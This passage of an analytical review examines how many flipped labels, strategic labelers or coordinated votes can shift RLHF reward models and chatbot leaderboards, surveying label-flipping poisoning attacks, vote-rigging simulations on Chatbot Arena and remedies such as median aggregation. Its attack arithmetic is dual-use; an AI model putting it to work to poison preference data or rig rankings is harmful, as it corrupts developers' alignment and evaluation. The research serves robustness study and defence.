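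Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain the failure as competition for influence over a limited set of weights. Comparisons in common directions, or between responses that differ a lot, affect the loss more and can override a small difference on which everyone agrees. The influence approximation implies the same, since both kinds of comparison add more to H. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that violations remain possible with two more flexible kinds of model, rewards that are polynomials of any fixed degree in the features and neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two. They recover Pareto optimality for linear rewards in an idealised dataset where feature differences all have the same length and point equally often in every direction.

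A reward model with shared features is therefore not equivalent to a Borda count, and the theorems about scoring rules don't apply to it directly. The square-root threshold still applies because the fitted weights vary smoothly with the labels, as the rewards did in unbalanced designs.

### The fewest flips that reach a target

*Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2026) contains the closest published calculation of a minimum number of flips. The attacker in the paper can flip labels in a finished dataset but can't alter the prompts or responses, and wants the fit to produce a particular reward function. The paper's N, the number of comparisons, is n above, and its n, the number of features, is d above.

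With fixed features, two sets of labels lead to the same reward function if they give the same n sums of feature differences. Kusaka and colleagues therefore look for the smallest total change in the label shares that produces the desired sums and keeps every share between 0 and 1. This problem is convex, so it has no false minima and standard software can solve it.

For example, suppose an attack on a model with a single feature flips 300 labels towards more of the feature and 100 towards less, all on comparisons with the same feature difference. The fit depends only on the net change of 200, so 200 flips towards more of the feature would have had the same effect. More generally, any change in the labels has a part that alters the n sums and a part that doesn't. When N is much larger than n, the second part can be large, and dropping it reduces the number of flips needed.

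The paper's bounds use the part of the original change that alters the sums, which has one entry v for each comparison. The minimum total change in the label shares is at least Σv² divided by the largest absolute value of v. It is at most Σ|v| if applying v keeps every share between 0 and 1. Otherwise, the upper bound uses a blend of v and the original change, and it never exceeds the total of the original change. In the example with 400 flips, the lower bound is exactly 200.

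Kusaka and colleagues tested this on random data with 1,000 or 3,000 features. The minimum cost typically fell below the original cost once there were about five comparisons per feature, and the reduction grew with the size of the dataset. The lower bound and Σ|v| differed by a factor of three to four.

They then took an existing attack that flips 5% of labels to make chatbots write longer answers, reduced the number of flips, and used DPO to train chatbots on both versions. The table lists the results in order of labels per feature, calculated here from their figures.

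| Dataset and chatbot | Labels per feature | Reduction in flips | Increase in answer length, original attack | Increase with fewer flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-13b | 14 | 8.2% | 25% | 37% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-7b | 18 | 10.6% | 29% | 29% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 24 | 13.4% | 44% | 40% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-13b | 31 | 20.0% | 163% | 127% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-7b | 39 | 29.8% | 108% | 87% |
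| HH-RLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 52 | 30.4% | 55% | 27% |

The saving rises with the number of labels per feature in all six cases. There was no saving on a third dataset, which had fewer training comparisons than the models had features. The reduced attacks were sometimes less effective. On HH-RLHF, the increase in length was smaller for all three chatbots and fell by half for Phi-3.5-mini.

Even the largest saving leaves about 5,600 flips out of 160,800 comparisons, far more than the square root of that total, which is about 401. But the calculation finds the fewest flips that reproduce a complete reward function, whereas a coalition that wants A above B can accept any reward function that ranks them that way. The result therefore isn't evidence against a square-root threshold.

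The difference in goals also changes the effect of adding features. Kusaka and colleagues prove that adding fixed features never makes a given target reward function easier to reach, and they suggest that models with more features are more robust. But extra features can make it easier to change a model's preference between a single pair of responses. In the example with lists, adding a feature cut the number of labels that bear on length from 10,000 to 100.

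The theory assumes that the fit reaches its exact optimum and that whoever flips the labels knows the data and the features. It also treats the share of labels for each response as continuous, though most comparisons have only one label. The most serious simplification is that the features are fixed, whereas developers usually train the whole model. Several sets of features may then fit the labels equally well, and the outcome depends on where training starts. In the worst case, the features collapse to a single one that matches the target reward. Only one sum then has to be matched, which can greatly reduce the number of flips needed. Kusaka and colleagues consider this bound too conservative, since real training need not end there. In their experiments, they trained the whole chatbot with DPO, and the calculation based on the initial features still reduced the number of flips without removing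 the effect.

### Shares in earlier experiments

*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) formulated preference-poisoning attacks mathematically and described all earlier work on them as empirical. In *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, one of the broadest of those earlier studies, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) flipped labels to promote or demote chosen outcomes in safety training for a language model, simulated robot control, Atari games and text-based recommendations. In many cases, flipping 1–10% of the labels succeeded almost every time, and in safety training 0.3% was enough. The success rate varied considerably between domains and between environments within one domain.

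We would expect such variation if targets depend on features with very different electorates, but other differences between the domains could also explain it. A share measured at only one dataset size can't show whether the number of flips grows in proportion to the dataset's size or to its square root. Researchers have found that a near-constant number of altered documents can be enough in pretraining, where a language model learns to predict text, but pretraining involves no comparisons or labelers.

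### One labeler against a hundred

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that a single strategic labeler can destroy almost all the welfare that a chatbot could provide, however many honest labelers there are. The method it analyses estimates separate feature weights for each labeler, averages them and chooses the responses that score best under the averaged weights. The paper's model limits the size of each labeler's weights and each response's features.

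The construction uses 101 labelers, with both caps set to 1. The first 100 labelers care slightly about clarity, with a weight of 0.01 each. The last one cares only about wit, with a weight of 1. Nobody cares about emojis. Response A has 0.99 units of clarity. Response B has 0.1 units of wit and 0.995 units of emojis. Added over all the labelers, A is worth 0.99 and B is worth 0.1, so A wins if everyone labels honestly. But if the last labeler labels as though only emojis mattered, with a weight of 1, B appears to be worth 0.995 and wins. The last labeler gains 0.1, and total welfare falls from 0.99 to 0.1. Reducing the wit in B can bring total welfare arbitrarily close to zero. Without the caps, the harm would be unbounded.

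The lie succeeds because the method assumes that each labeler's preference is as strong as it appears. The lie can also work on a standard reward model, which pools all the labels in one fit and counts each label once. Suppose each labeler supplies the same large number of labels on comparisons that differ by one unit of a single feature. The 100 honest labelers choose the clearer response only 50.25% of the time, because Bradley-Terry labelers with weak preferences choose almost at random. If the last labeler always chooses the response with more emojis and everybody else ignores emojis, that response gets about 50.5% of the labels. The pooled fit then gives emojis a weight of 0.02 and clarity a weight of 0.01, so B wins again.

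If the honest labelers chose the clearer response 60% of the time, clarity would have a weight of about 0.4, and one labeler in 101 couldn't come close to reversing the order. The paper doesn't analyse pooled fits; these figures follow from the influence of each label. In a pooled fit, one liar can therefore reverse the order set by a hundred honest labelers only where the honest labels are nearly tied.

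Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that any strategyproof method, meaning one that gives labelers no incentive to lie, achieves at most 1/k of the best possible welfare in the worst case with k labelers. They convert the problem into an election and apply the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem and its extension to random choices. A strategyproof rule must then follow one fixed voter, choose between two fixed options, or pick at random among rules of these kinds. The chatbot that copies a random labeler does not beat this limit. In the worst case, every labeler has a different favorite, and they all share a second choice that is almost as good but that the chatbot never gives.

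### A median of fitted models

Their remedy replaces the average with a median. It estimates each labeler's weights separately, takes the median weight for each feature, and chooses the policy that does best under the most pessimistic medians consistent with the estimation error. In the example, 100 of the 101 labelers give emojis a weight of zero, so the median is zero whatever the last one reports. In general, exaggerating doesn't help a labeler, because moving a value further from the median on the same side doesn't change the median. Reporting a value on the opposite side can only move the median away from what the labeler wants.

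The guarantee is approximate because labels reveal weights imperfectly. With high probability, a labeler can gain at most a constant times

κ √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

by lying, where n is now the number of labels per labeler, δ is the allowed probability of failure, and κ measures how well that labeler's comparisons cover the features of every policy the chatbot might adopt. Four times as many labels per person halve the bound. The guarantee also assumes that the chatbot can adjust each feature independently, for example by becoming warmer without becoming longer. Real responses often involve trade-offs, and the authors introduce the assumption because the 1/k limit would otherwise apply.

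The method also loses some welfare even if everybody is honest. With k labelers, d features and n labels per person, the paper bounds the loss by √(d/k) + k√(d/n), apart from constants, logarithms and a coverage factor. For 100 labelers and ten features, reducing the second term to 0.1 takes ten million labels from each person. This is an upper bound, so fewer might be enough in practice. But people in Community Alignment supplied about 65 comparisons each on average, which isn't nearly enough to fit thousands of features separately for each person.

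The first term may be too optimistic. It relies on the median of the labelers' weights approaching their average as more labelers join, which needn't happen if preferences are skewed. Suppose 60% of people slightly like a feature, with a weight of 0.1, and 40% strongly dislike it, with a weight of −1. The median stays at 0.1 and the average at −0.34 no matter how many people take part. Following the median would mean favoring the feature even though it lowers average welfare.

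The guarantee also doesn't cover coalitions, since it limits what one labeler can gain while everyone else's labels stay fixed. If the weights are known exactly and the chatbot can adjust each feature independently, its choice on a feature depends only on the sign of the median weight, which amounts to a majority vote among the labelers on whether they want more or less of that feature. Using the median keeps labelers from gaining influence by exaggerating. But when labelers are evenly and independently split, the ordinary square-root threshold applies again, with one vote per labeler no matter how many labels each supplies.

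## Are near-tie comparisons the easiest to move?

Whether near-tie comparisons are the easiest to move depends on what a coalition wants to change. It needs the fewest labels to reverse the order of two responses when they are nearly tied, and that order decides what best-of-N sampling picks. In reinforcement learning, the size of the reward gap also matters, and a single label changes it most where nearly everybody agrees.

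### Order and size

Suppose a reward model fits one comparison on its own, with N labels, and a share p of them favor A. To bring A and B level, a coalition has to flip N(p − 1/2) labels. The reward gap is ln(p/(1 − p)), which changes at a rate of 1/(p(1 − p)) as p changes. Since one flip changes p by 1/N, it moves the gap by about

1 / (N p(1 − p)).

The table gives both quantities for 1,000 labels. Its last column gives the number of flips, √(N p(1 − p)), needed to move the gap as far as chance typically does.

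| Split | Reward gap | Flips to reach a tie | Change in the gap from one flip | Flips that match the sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 0 | 0 | 0.004 | 16 |
| 55–45 | 0.20 | 50 | 0.004 | 16 |
| 70–30 | 0.85 | 200 | 0.005 | 14 |
| 90–10 | 2.20 | 400 | 0.011 | 9 |
| 99–1 | 4.60 | 490 | 0.10 | 3 |

The zero in the first row assumes that the recorded labels split exactly evenly. If the honest labelers are evenly split but their labels vary by chance, one response will typically lead by about 32 labels, and it takes 16 flips to cancel that lead.

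At every split, it takes a coalition of square-root size to shift the gap by as much as chance does. A coalition of that size is enough to reverse the order only near a tie.

Starting from a 99–1 split, each flip has less effect than the one before because the labels become more evenly divided. The first 81 flips halve the gap, and removing the other half takes another 409. If every flip had the initial effect of 0.10, the 490 flips would add up to 49, ten times the actual gap.

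The fitted probability, by contrast, moves by 0.001 per flip at every split, so a coalition's average influence on a chatbot that copies random labelers doesn't depend on how contested the comparisons are. The sensitivity of consensus comparisons may therefore be only an artefact of measuring in rewards.

Near-tie comparisons are mostly the easiest to move when a chatbot chooses between two responses that started out equally likely. With the training penalty τ at 0.1, one flip on the 50–50 comparison changes the chatbot's answers by about one percentage point, while one flip on the 99–1 comparison has no visible effect because the chatbot already gives the majority's response almost every time.

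The size of the gap starts to matter when something else offsets it, such as the chatbot's original tendency to give the other response. Suppose that 99% of labelers prefer A, but the chatbot originally gave A only 1% of the time. At τ = 1 the two cancel, and the trained chatbot gives A half the time. One flip then lowers that share by 2.4 percentage points, compared with 0.1 points for a flip on an evenly split comparison between two responses the chatbot originally gave equally often.

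### Why a surprising label counts for more

Adding, dropping and flipping a label have different effects because of the residual, which measures how strongly and in which direction a label moves the fit. The residual is 1 − p for a label favoring A and −p for one favoring B. Adding a label moves the reward gap by its residual divided by N p(1 − p), and dropping it moves the gap by the same amount in the other direction. A flip drops one label and adds the opposite one, so its effect is the sum of those two changes.

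| Operation, with 1,000 labels | Change in A's lead over B at 50–50 | Change at 99–1 |
|---|---|---|
| Add a label for A | +0.002 | +0.001 |
| Add a label for B | −0.002 | −0.10 |
| Drop a label for A | −0.002 | −0.001 |
| Drop a label for B | +0.002 | +0.10 |
| Flip a label from A to B | −0.004 | −0.10 |

On a near tie, as in an election, flipping one label has the same effect as adding two. On the 99–1 comparison, flipping a majority label does only about as much as adding one dissenting label, because removing one of the 990 majority labels barely changes the fit. A coalition that adds its labels to the majority side also has almost no effect. But removing all ten dissenting labels would send the reward gap to infinity in an unrestricted fit.

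None of this makes the consensus easier to overturn. Bringing A and B level still takes 980 added or dropped labels, or 490 flips.

When a model fits many comparisons together, a label's effect on the target pair depends on its residual multiplied by the influence its features give it over that pair. The labels with the most effect are therefore surprising choices on comparisons that bear on the target pair.

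### Strong preferences and a third response

Large gaps can also offset each other when labelers compare two responses, A and B, only with a third, C. The model's estimate of the gap between A and B is then the difference between the A-to-C and B-to-C gaps.

Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, studied how far such an inferred preference moves when one of the probabilities behind it changes slightly. Write P_AB for the probability that A beats B. Under the Bradley-Terry model, their formula for the rate at which P_AB changes with P_AC simplifies to

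P_AB(1 − P_AB) / (P_AC(1 − P_AC)).

The rate is high when P_AC is close to 0 or 1 but P_AB is not, which happens when C is much better or much worse than both A and B. They prove that the rate has no upper limit for the Bradley-Terry model or for any other smooth, strictly increasing curve with the same symmetry. Very high rates require an unusual combination of probabilities, though. If the probabilities that A beats C and that C beats B were each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, their area formula implies that the rate would exceed 2 in about 7% of cases and 10 in about 0.3%.

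In their main example, B beats C with a probability of 0.98. Two training runs on the same data put the probability that A beats C at 0.9999 and 0.9801. According to the paper, the inferred probability that A beats B is then about 0.96 in the first run and 0.50 in the second. (The formula actually gives 0.995 for the first run, so the drop is slightly larger than the paper reports.)

If the share of labelers who prefer C to A rises from one in 10,000 to one in 50, a change of about two percentage points, the reward gap between A and C falls from 9.2 to 3.9. Counting the labels that must flip to reverse a ranking is more informative. If each of the two comparisons has 1,000 labels, and A beats C by 990 to 10 while B beats C by 980 to 20, A's reward is 0.70 higher than B's, and 11 flips on the A-C comparison put B ahead. If A had instead beaten C by 587 to 413 and B had lost to C by the same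 score, A would again be 0.70 ahead, but reversing the order would take about 175 flips.

So a coalition can reverse the order of two responses by flipping a few consensus comparisons, provided labelers haven't compared those two directly. But chance is also more likely to reverse the order in such cases. A's lead over B is 1.8 times its sampling error in the version that takes 11 flips, and 7.7 times in the version that takes 175. The first version takes fewer flips because A and B are nearly tied relative to the noise, even though labelers agreed almost unanimously on every comparison they saw.

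Xu and Kankanhalli tested whether trained chatbots are this sensitive. They wrote synthetic datasets of preferences among dogs, cats and birds. In every dataset, the first animal beat the second 99% of the time. How often the second beat the third varied across datasets from 0% to 100%, in steps of five points. No dataset compared the first with the third. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each dataset with DPO, repeated the training three times, and asked the resulting chatbots 200 times which animal they preferred.

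The chatbots' preferences went from near 0 to near 1 after comparatively small changes in the data. When the first animal beat the second only half the time, preferences changed roughly in proportion to the data. A second chatbot, Zephyr-7B, gave similar results with the 99% preference.

The results match the theory only loosely. If the second animal beats the third 5% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model already predicts that the first beats the third 84% of the time, so most of the swing should occur between the first two datasets. Xu and Kankanhalli acknowledge that some large shifts happened where the formula doesn't predict high sensitivity, and suggest that the chatbots' existing biases or training difficulties might have caused them.

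They also looked for strong preferences in two existing reward models, using 8,552 comparisons from HH-RLHF. A model with 70 billion parameters gave the labeler's choice a probability of at least 0.99 in 21% of comparisons, and a smaller model did so in 2%. The larger model also gave the labeler's choice a probability below 0.05 in 14% of comparisons. Its extreme probabilities are therefore partly due to overconfidence and shouldn't be used to count consensus comparisons.

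With the larger model, they constructed a case in which a trivial edit reversed the model's preference. The model preferred a short refusal of a harmful request to a brief harmful answer with a probability of 95%. After they added a hesitant sentence to the refusal, the probability fell to 44%. When the alternative was a longer harmful answer, the same edit lowered the probability only from 99.9% to 98.2%. Someone who tested the reward model only on the second comparison would hardly have noticed the edit's effect.

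As a remedy, Xu and Kankanhalli propose having labelers rank three or more responses at once. The usual model for such data, Plackett-Luce, treats a ranking as a series of choices in which the labeler picks the best response, then the best of the rest, and so on. They prove that the area of possible probabilities where sensitivity is high is smaller for these rankings than for pairs, and that it shrinks further as the rankings get longer.

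But that result concerns the probability of a complete ranking. Three responses have six possible rankings, so the probability of any one of them can change less. The gap between two rewards still follows from ratios of probabilities, as it does with pairs, so the theorem doesn't establish that the order of two responses is harder for a coalition to reverse. Rankings do help, because a labeler who ranks A, B and C has compared A with B directly. They also cost more to collect, as the paper notes.

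### Two votes out of 57,477

AI arenas provide the best evidence on how few real labels can reverse a ranking. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change which chatbots rank highest.

Trying every possible set of votes would take far too long, so they used an approximation. They began with the closest pair of chatbots on either side of the cut-off, such as first and second place. For every vote in the dataset, they estimated how much dropping it would change the gap between the two. They then dropped the votes with the largest effects in the required direction and refitted the rankings, so every reversal they report does occur when those votes are dropped. The method may still miss a smaller set, for example when several votes have a large effect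 together but none does alone.

The table shows how many dropped votes or matches were enough to change first place. It includes two sports datasets for comparison. The square roots were added for this report.

| Dataset | Votes or matches | Square root | Dropped | Share dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 240 | 2 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 331 | 17 | 0.02% |
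| Chatbot Arena, votes by AI judges | 49,938 | 223 | 9 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 173 | 28 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | 10,501 | 102 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 156 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, AI judges | 2,400 | 49 | 40 | 1.7% |
| ATP tennis | 278 | 17 | 6 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench, human votes | 3,355 | 58 | 92 | 2.7% |

On Chatbot Arena, dropping two votes was enough to swap the models in first and second place, both versions of GPT-4. Dropping three swapped fifth and sixth place, and dropping one swapped tenth and eleventh.

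The two votes that decided first place show how strongly a surprising label can affect the fit. In both, a user preferred a much weaker chatbot to one of the GPT-4 versions. If the fit gives the strong chatbot a 95% chance of winning, dropping a defeat has 19 times the effect of dropping a win. When Huang and colleagues showed GPT-5.1 the responses, it rated the losing one clearly better both times. The users may have voted carelessly or had unusual tastes, but the fit gives their votes the same weight either way.

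Two votes is far below 240, the square root of 57,477, but the square-root threshold applies to a bloc that forms before the vote. Huang and colleagues started from a finished count, when the lead was already known and happened to be almost zero. Even when 10,000 voters each choose by tossing a fair coin, about one election in 40 ends with a lead of two votes or fewer.

Dropping votes at random gives a rough estimate of how close the top two chatbots were. First place stayed the same in 77 of 100 trials when 1% of the votes (about 575) were dropped, and in 97% of trials when 0.1% were dropped. Dropping a random share f of the votes shifts a fitted gap by about √f times its sampling error, so a 1% drop shifts it by about a tenth of the sampling error. For that shift to change the order 23% of the time, the gap must be about 7% of the sampling error. The 0.1% result implies about 6%.

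Two equally good chatbots would end up that close only about one time in twenty. If two votes of this weight were just enough to close the gap, closing a gap as large as the sampling error would have taken roughly 15 to 30 of them. That is still well below 240, partly because these votes are the most influential in the dataset, and partly because the relevant electorate is the votes that involve the two chatbots, not the whole dataset.

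The number of dropped votes in the table doesn't grow with the square root of the dataset's size. The basketball record has the most matches but needed only 17. Huang and colleagues found that the gap between the two competitors mattered more. After they removed every vote involving the second-place chatbot, changing the leader took 38 dropped votes. After they removed every vote involving the second- to fifth-place chatbots, it took 63.

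MT-bench was the most robust of the AI leaderboards. Changing its leader required dropping 92 votes, which is 1.6 times the square root of the number of votes in the dataset. It is the only case in the table where the number exceeds the square root. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is robust because its 80 questions were carefully designed to tell chatbots apart and its human labelers were experts, mostly graduate students. But it also covers only six chatbots, so the leader may simply have been further ahead of its nearest rival.

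Some arenas avoid overstating small leads by letting chatbots share a place when the confidence intervals around their rewards overlap. When Huang and colleagues repeated the analysis with that rule, they had to drop 29 votes instead of two to change the set of chatbots in first place on Chatbot Arena. This set also changes when another chatbot joins the leader, which is a smaller change than the leader losing first place.

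### How many coordinated votes a rank takes

A group that adds votes to a leaderboard can't pick out the most influential ones afterwards, and estimates of how many votes it would need are much higher. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) simulated coordinated voting on past data from Chatbot Arena. Moving the second-place chatbot to first took 696 votes. Among the top five, moving a chatbot up or down one place took between 163 and 3,125 votes.

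The move that took 163 votes involved a chatbot that already had 19,307. The square root of 19,307 is 139, so 163 is about what a near tie requires. The move that took 3,125 votes involved a chatbot that already had 77,509. Those 3,125 votes are 11 times the square root of the chatbot's total (278) and 4% of the total itself, so the next chatbot was probably many sampling errors away, and the number of votes needed would grow in proportion to the total. Both square-root and proportional thresholds therefore seem to occur within the same top five.

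Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, simulated a larger record of about 1.7 million votes on 129 chatbots. They report that hundreds of coordinated votes can improve a chatbot's rank. With 20,000 votes, about 1.2% of the record, their most effective strategies raised chatbots about ten places on average. Up to 100,000 votes from ordinary users reduced that gain by only about one place.

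All of these figures come from offline simulations. Chatbot Arena's operators said in early 2025 that they knew of no attempt to manipulate the real leaderboard and were adding protections to make manipulation harder.

### From chatbots to responses

Leaderboards and reward models usually use the same Bradley-Terry likelihood. Leaderboards are therefore good evidence that a few surprising labels can decide the order of two items with nearly equal rewards, but poor evidence of how many labels this takes in a reward model, because leaderboard chatbots don't share features.

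We also can't learn from leaderboards how often the labels that most influence the comparison between two responses come from other prompts. Every vote that Huang and colleagues had to drop from Chatbot Arena to swap two chatbots' ranks involved at least one of those two chatbots.

People also care which model is first on a leaderboard before anyone looks at the votes. But a reward model ranks millions of possible pairs, and some of them will always have almost equal rewards. Finding a pair whose order reverses when two labels are dropped would mean little, especially if the two responses are equally good. A fair test would have to choose the pair first, for instance two opposite answers to a political question, and then count how many labels must be dropped to reverse their order.

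Such a test would need more than one refit. The Bradley-Terry fit for a leaderboard has a single best solution, so if first place changes after two votes are removed, the removal caused the change. But two reward models trained on the same labels can disagree about a near tie. To attribute a reversal to the dropped labels, researchers would have to train several models with those labels and several without them, then compare how often each group ranks A above B.

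## Does data on which most people agree protect a contested comparison?

Consensus comparisons protect a contested one only if the reward model uses some of the same features to score both. A million near-unanimous labels add no protection if there are no shared features. If a single feature decides both, a few thousand consensus labels can prevent any small coalition from reversing the contested order, but they do so by outweighing the labels on the contested comparison itself. Real data lies between these extremes. No paper seems to have worked out these cases, so the arithmetic below applies the fit equation and influence approximation for shared features.

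### Shared and separate features

In the earlier example, with 400 evenly split comparisons on religious quotations, flipping about ten labels shifts the weight on quotations as much as chance does. That number stays the same if developers add 10,000 comparisons in which one response is clearer and 90% of labelers choose it, provided clarity is a separate feature and no comparison differs in both clarity and quotations.

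Suppose instead that the extra 10,000 comparisons also concern quotations, but from conversations where users had asked for a verse, and that 90% of labelers chose the response that quotes one. If the model has only one feature for quotations, the sign of its weight follows the total lead. Honest labelers give quotations a lead of 9,000 − 1,000 = 8,000, and evenly split comparisons add nothing on average. Each flip reduces the lead by two, so reversing the sign takes 4,000 flips, whether there are 400 evenly split labels or a million. A coalition that controlled all 400 contested labels would have far too few to reverse it.

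The size of the model's weight on quotations depends on the mix of consensus and contested labels. With 400 evenly split labels, 9,200 of the 10,400 labels favor quotations, so the model gives the quoting response an 88% chance of winning even where people divide 50–50. With a million evenly split labels, that chance falls to 50.4%. If the people who labeled the 400 contested comparisons had leaned 55–45 against quotations, the model would have ranked those responses against their wishes without any coalition. The consensus labels also protect only against a coalition that wants fewer quotations, since one that wants more already has what it wants.

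### Responses that differ in two ways

Most pairs of responses differ in several features. Suppose again that clarity and quotation are separate features, so the 90–10 split gives clarity a weight of ln 9 = 2.20. A coalition wants response A, which contains a quotation, to rank above response B, which is clearer. The table shows how many of the 400 quotation labels the coalition must flip for A to score the same as B.

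| B's advantage in clarity | B's lead in reward | Flips needed | Share of the 400 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.1 units | 0.22 | 22 | 5.5% |
| 0.5 units | 1.10 | 100 | 25% |
| 1 unit | 2.20 | 160 | 40% |

The coalition flipped 100 labels, a quarter of those that bear on quotations. If the whole dataset has a million labels, the flips are 0.01% of it, but citing that percentage would wrongly imply that a negligible change can overturn a solid lead.

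The share of the dataset can also mislead in the other direction. If developers assign comparisons at random, a coalition with 1% of the labelers supplies 10,000 of the million labels, but only about four of the 400 on quotations. To supply 20, the number that matches chance variation, it needs 5% of the labelers. Shifting the reward for a rare feature therefore takes a tiny share of the labels but a much larger share of the labelers, unless coalition members can choose what they label. In an early Anthropic interface that Lambert reproduces, labelers held the conversation themselves, so they could steer it to any subject.

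The table also assumes that nobody compared a pair like A and B directly. Suppose all 400 comparisons weigh a quotation against half a unit of clarity, and honest labelers split evenly. Fitting that split raises the weight on quotations to 1.10, which cancels B's advantage. The 10,000 labels on clarity then give B no lead, and flipping ten labels is again enough to match chance variation. Consensus data protects a contested comparison only if the model has no spare feature it can use to fit the contested labels separately.

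Regularization, a penalty that keeps weights small, restores some of the protection. Suppose training adds 25 times the square of each weight to the total loss. The weight on clarity hardly changes because 10,000 labels support it, but the 400 labels can no longer raise the weight on quotations enough to cancel it. B then leads by about 0.35, although people who compared such pairs directly were evenly split, and it takes about 52 flips to bring A level with B. If the 400 comparisons differed only in quotations, as in the table, the penalty would raise the number of flips needed for half a unit of clarity from 100 to 148. It is not known how much real reward models rely on shared features for contested comparisons.

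### Near-unanimous labels fix the sign better than the size

Each label adds P(1 − P) to the evidence about the size of a weight, where P is the fitted probability. That is 0.25 for an even split, 0.09 for a 90–10 split and 0.0099 for a 99–1 split. Ten thousand labels that split 99–1 estimate a weight's size about as precisely as 400 evenly split labels, with a sampling error of 0.1 in both cases.

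Reversing the sign of a feature's weight would take 4,900 flips if 10,000 labels were split 99–1. But the first flips against near-unanimous labels have the most effect on the weight's size, and 100 of them reduce it from 4.60 to 3.89. If B relies on half a unit of such a feature to stay ahead of A, its lead shrinks by 0.35. Near-unanimous data can therefore leave a contested comparison vulnerable if the order depends on the size of the feature's weight as well as its sign.

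### What developers do with disagreement

Most developers publish little about how they handle disagreement. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has come with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The largest recent public datasets come from NVIDIA's HelpSteer series. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, describe the process for one with 40,476 comparisons and more than 6,400 labelers. Three to five people labeled each comparison on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. Four rules then turned their labels into training data:

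- If anyone chose an extra option, "Neither response is valid", the comparison was removed.
- Only the three labels that agreed most closely counted.
- If those three were more than two points apart, the comparison was removed, because it might be too subjective or labelers might have missed something.
- Otherwise, the three labels were averaged and rounded to a whole number. The reward model didn't train on comparisons that rounded to zero.

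Together, these rules keep a comparison only if all three retained labels favor the same response. Labels that favor opposite responses can be within two points of each other only if they are −1 and 1, and the average of any mix of three such labels rounds to zero. The model therefore trains only on comparisons where labelers appear to agree, although two of the five original labelers may have disagreed.

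Wang and colleagues report agreement of 0.89, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and attribute it partly to the filtering. *HelpSteer2* (2024), which describes the previous dataset, reports 0.71 for helpfulness ratings after developers dropped outlying labels and removed labelers who often disagreed with others. When Zhang and colleagues included all of that dataset's labels, agreement was 0.39. So high agreement in a published dataset is weak evidence that people agreed about the responses.

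Other projects also discard disputed data. *Omni-Reward* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, removed 15% of its samples because labelers couldn't reach a consensus. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of developers' practices, Anthropic's 2022 work left out the weakest preferences and gave all others equal weight.

Weak preferences may be less reliable than strong ones. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their comparisons after three days. They chose the same response 74% of the time when they had first called it much better, and 59% when they had called it slightly better. The researchers then tested models only on the stronger preferences. But the percentages imply just 46 strong and 29 slight preferences, so the difference could be due to chance.

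### A coalition among three labelers

Majority voting is a simpler way to combine several labels. Suppose 10% of labelers belong to a coalition, developers assign labelers at random, and honest labelers split evenly. The coalition's response then gets each label with probability p = 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.55. It wins a majority of three with probability

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 57.5%.

If honest labelers favor the other response 90–10, p is 0.19 and the coalition's response gets 9.5% of the votes. The table compares majority voting with two alternatives, using every label separately and keeping only unanimous comparisons.

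| Training data | Honest split 50–50, no coalition | Same, 10% coalition | Honest split 90–10 against, no coalition | Same, 10% coalition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every label separately | 50% | 55% | 10% | 19% |
| Majority of three | 50% | 57.5% | 2.8% | 9.5% |
| Unanimous comparisons only | 50% | 64.6% | 0.1% | 1.3% |

Majority voting protects comparisons on which most people agree but enlarges the coalition's effect on contested ones. A unanimity rule strengthens both effects. If the model fits each comparison separately, requiring three labels to agree triples every reward gap, because the odds change from p/(1 − p) to p³/(1 − p)³, so the coalition's lead on the contested comparison grows from 0.20 to 0.60.

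That makes it easier to move a contested comparison in reinforcement learning, where the size of the gap matters, but not easier to win it. Combining labels also leaves fewer data points, so chance moves the gap more. Near an even split, a coalition needs about 15% more labels to match chance under either rule than it would if every label counted separately. The square-root threshold still applies, with a slightly larger constant.

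On the consensus comparison, the coalition shifts the reward gap by 0.75 if every label counts separately and by 1.29 under majority voting. The order is harder to reverse because the lead from honest labels starts out larger, but the size of the gap is less stable.

The calculation depends on assigning labelers to comparisons at random. On a 90–10 comparison with three labelers, one coalition member raises the minority answer's chance of winning the vote from 2.8% to 19%, and two members guarantee that it wins. If the coalition makes up 10% of labelers, random assignment puts two or more members on the same comparison only 2.8% of the time.

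### Strength ratings and AI judges

Wang and colleagues trained their standard reward models with a scaled Bradley-Terry loss, which gives stronger preferences more weight. This can help a coalition whose members exaggerate. Suppose "much better" counts three times as much as "slightly better", each label enters the fit separately, and honest labelers are evenly split with only slight preferences. By always reporting strong preferences, a 10% coalition raises its response's share of the total weight from 55% to 62.5%. On a consensus comparison where honest labelers also have strong preferences, exaggerating gains nothing. Wang and colleagues reduce this effect by dropping outliers and then averaging three labels.

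Strength ratings can also make a reward model less decisive. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that a model trained on them made fewer large errors and less confident predictions when preferences were subtle. A smaller reward gap represents a near tie more faithfully, but fewer flips can reverse it.

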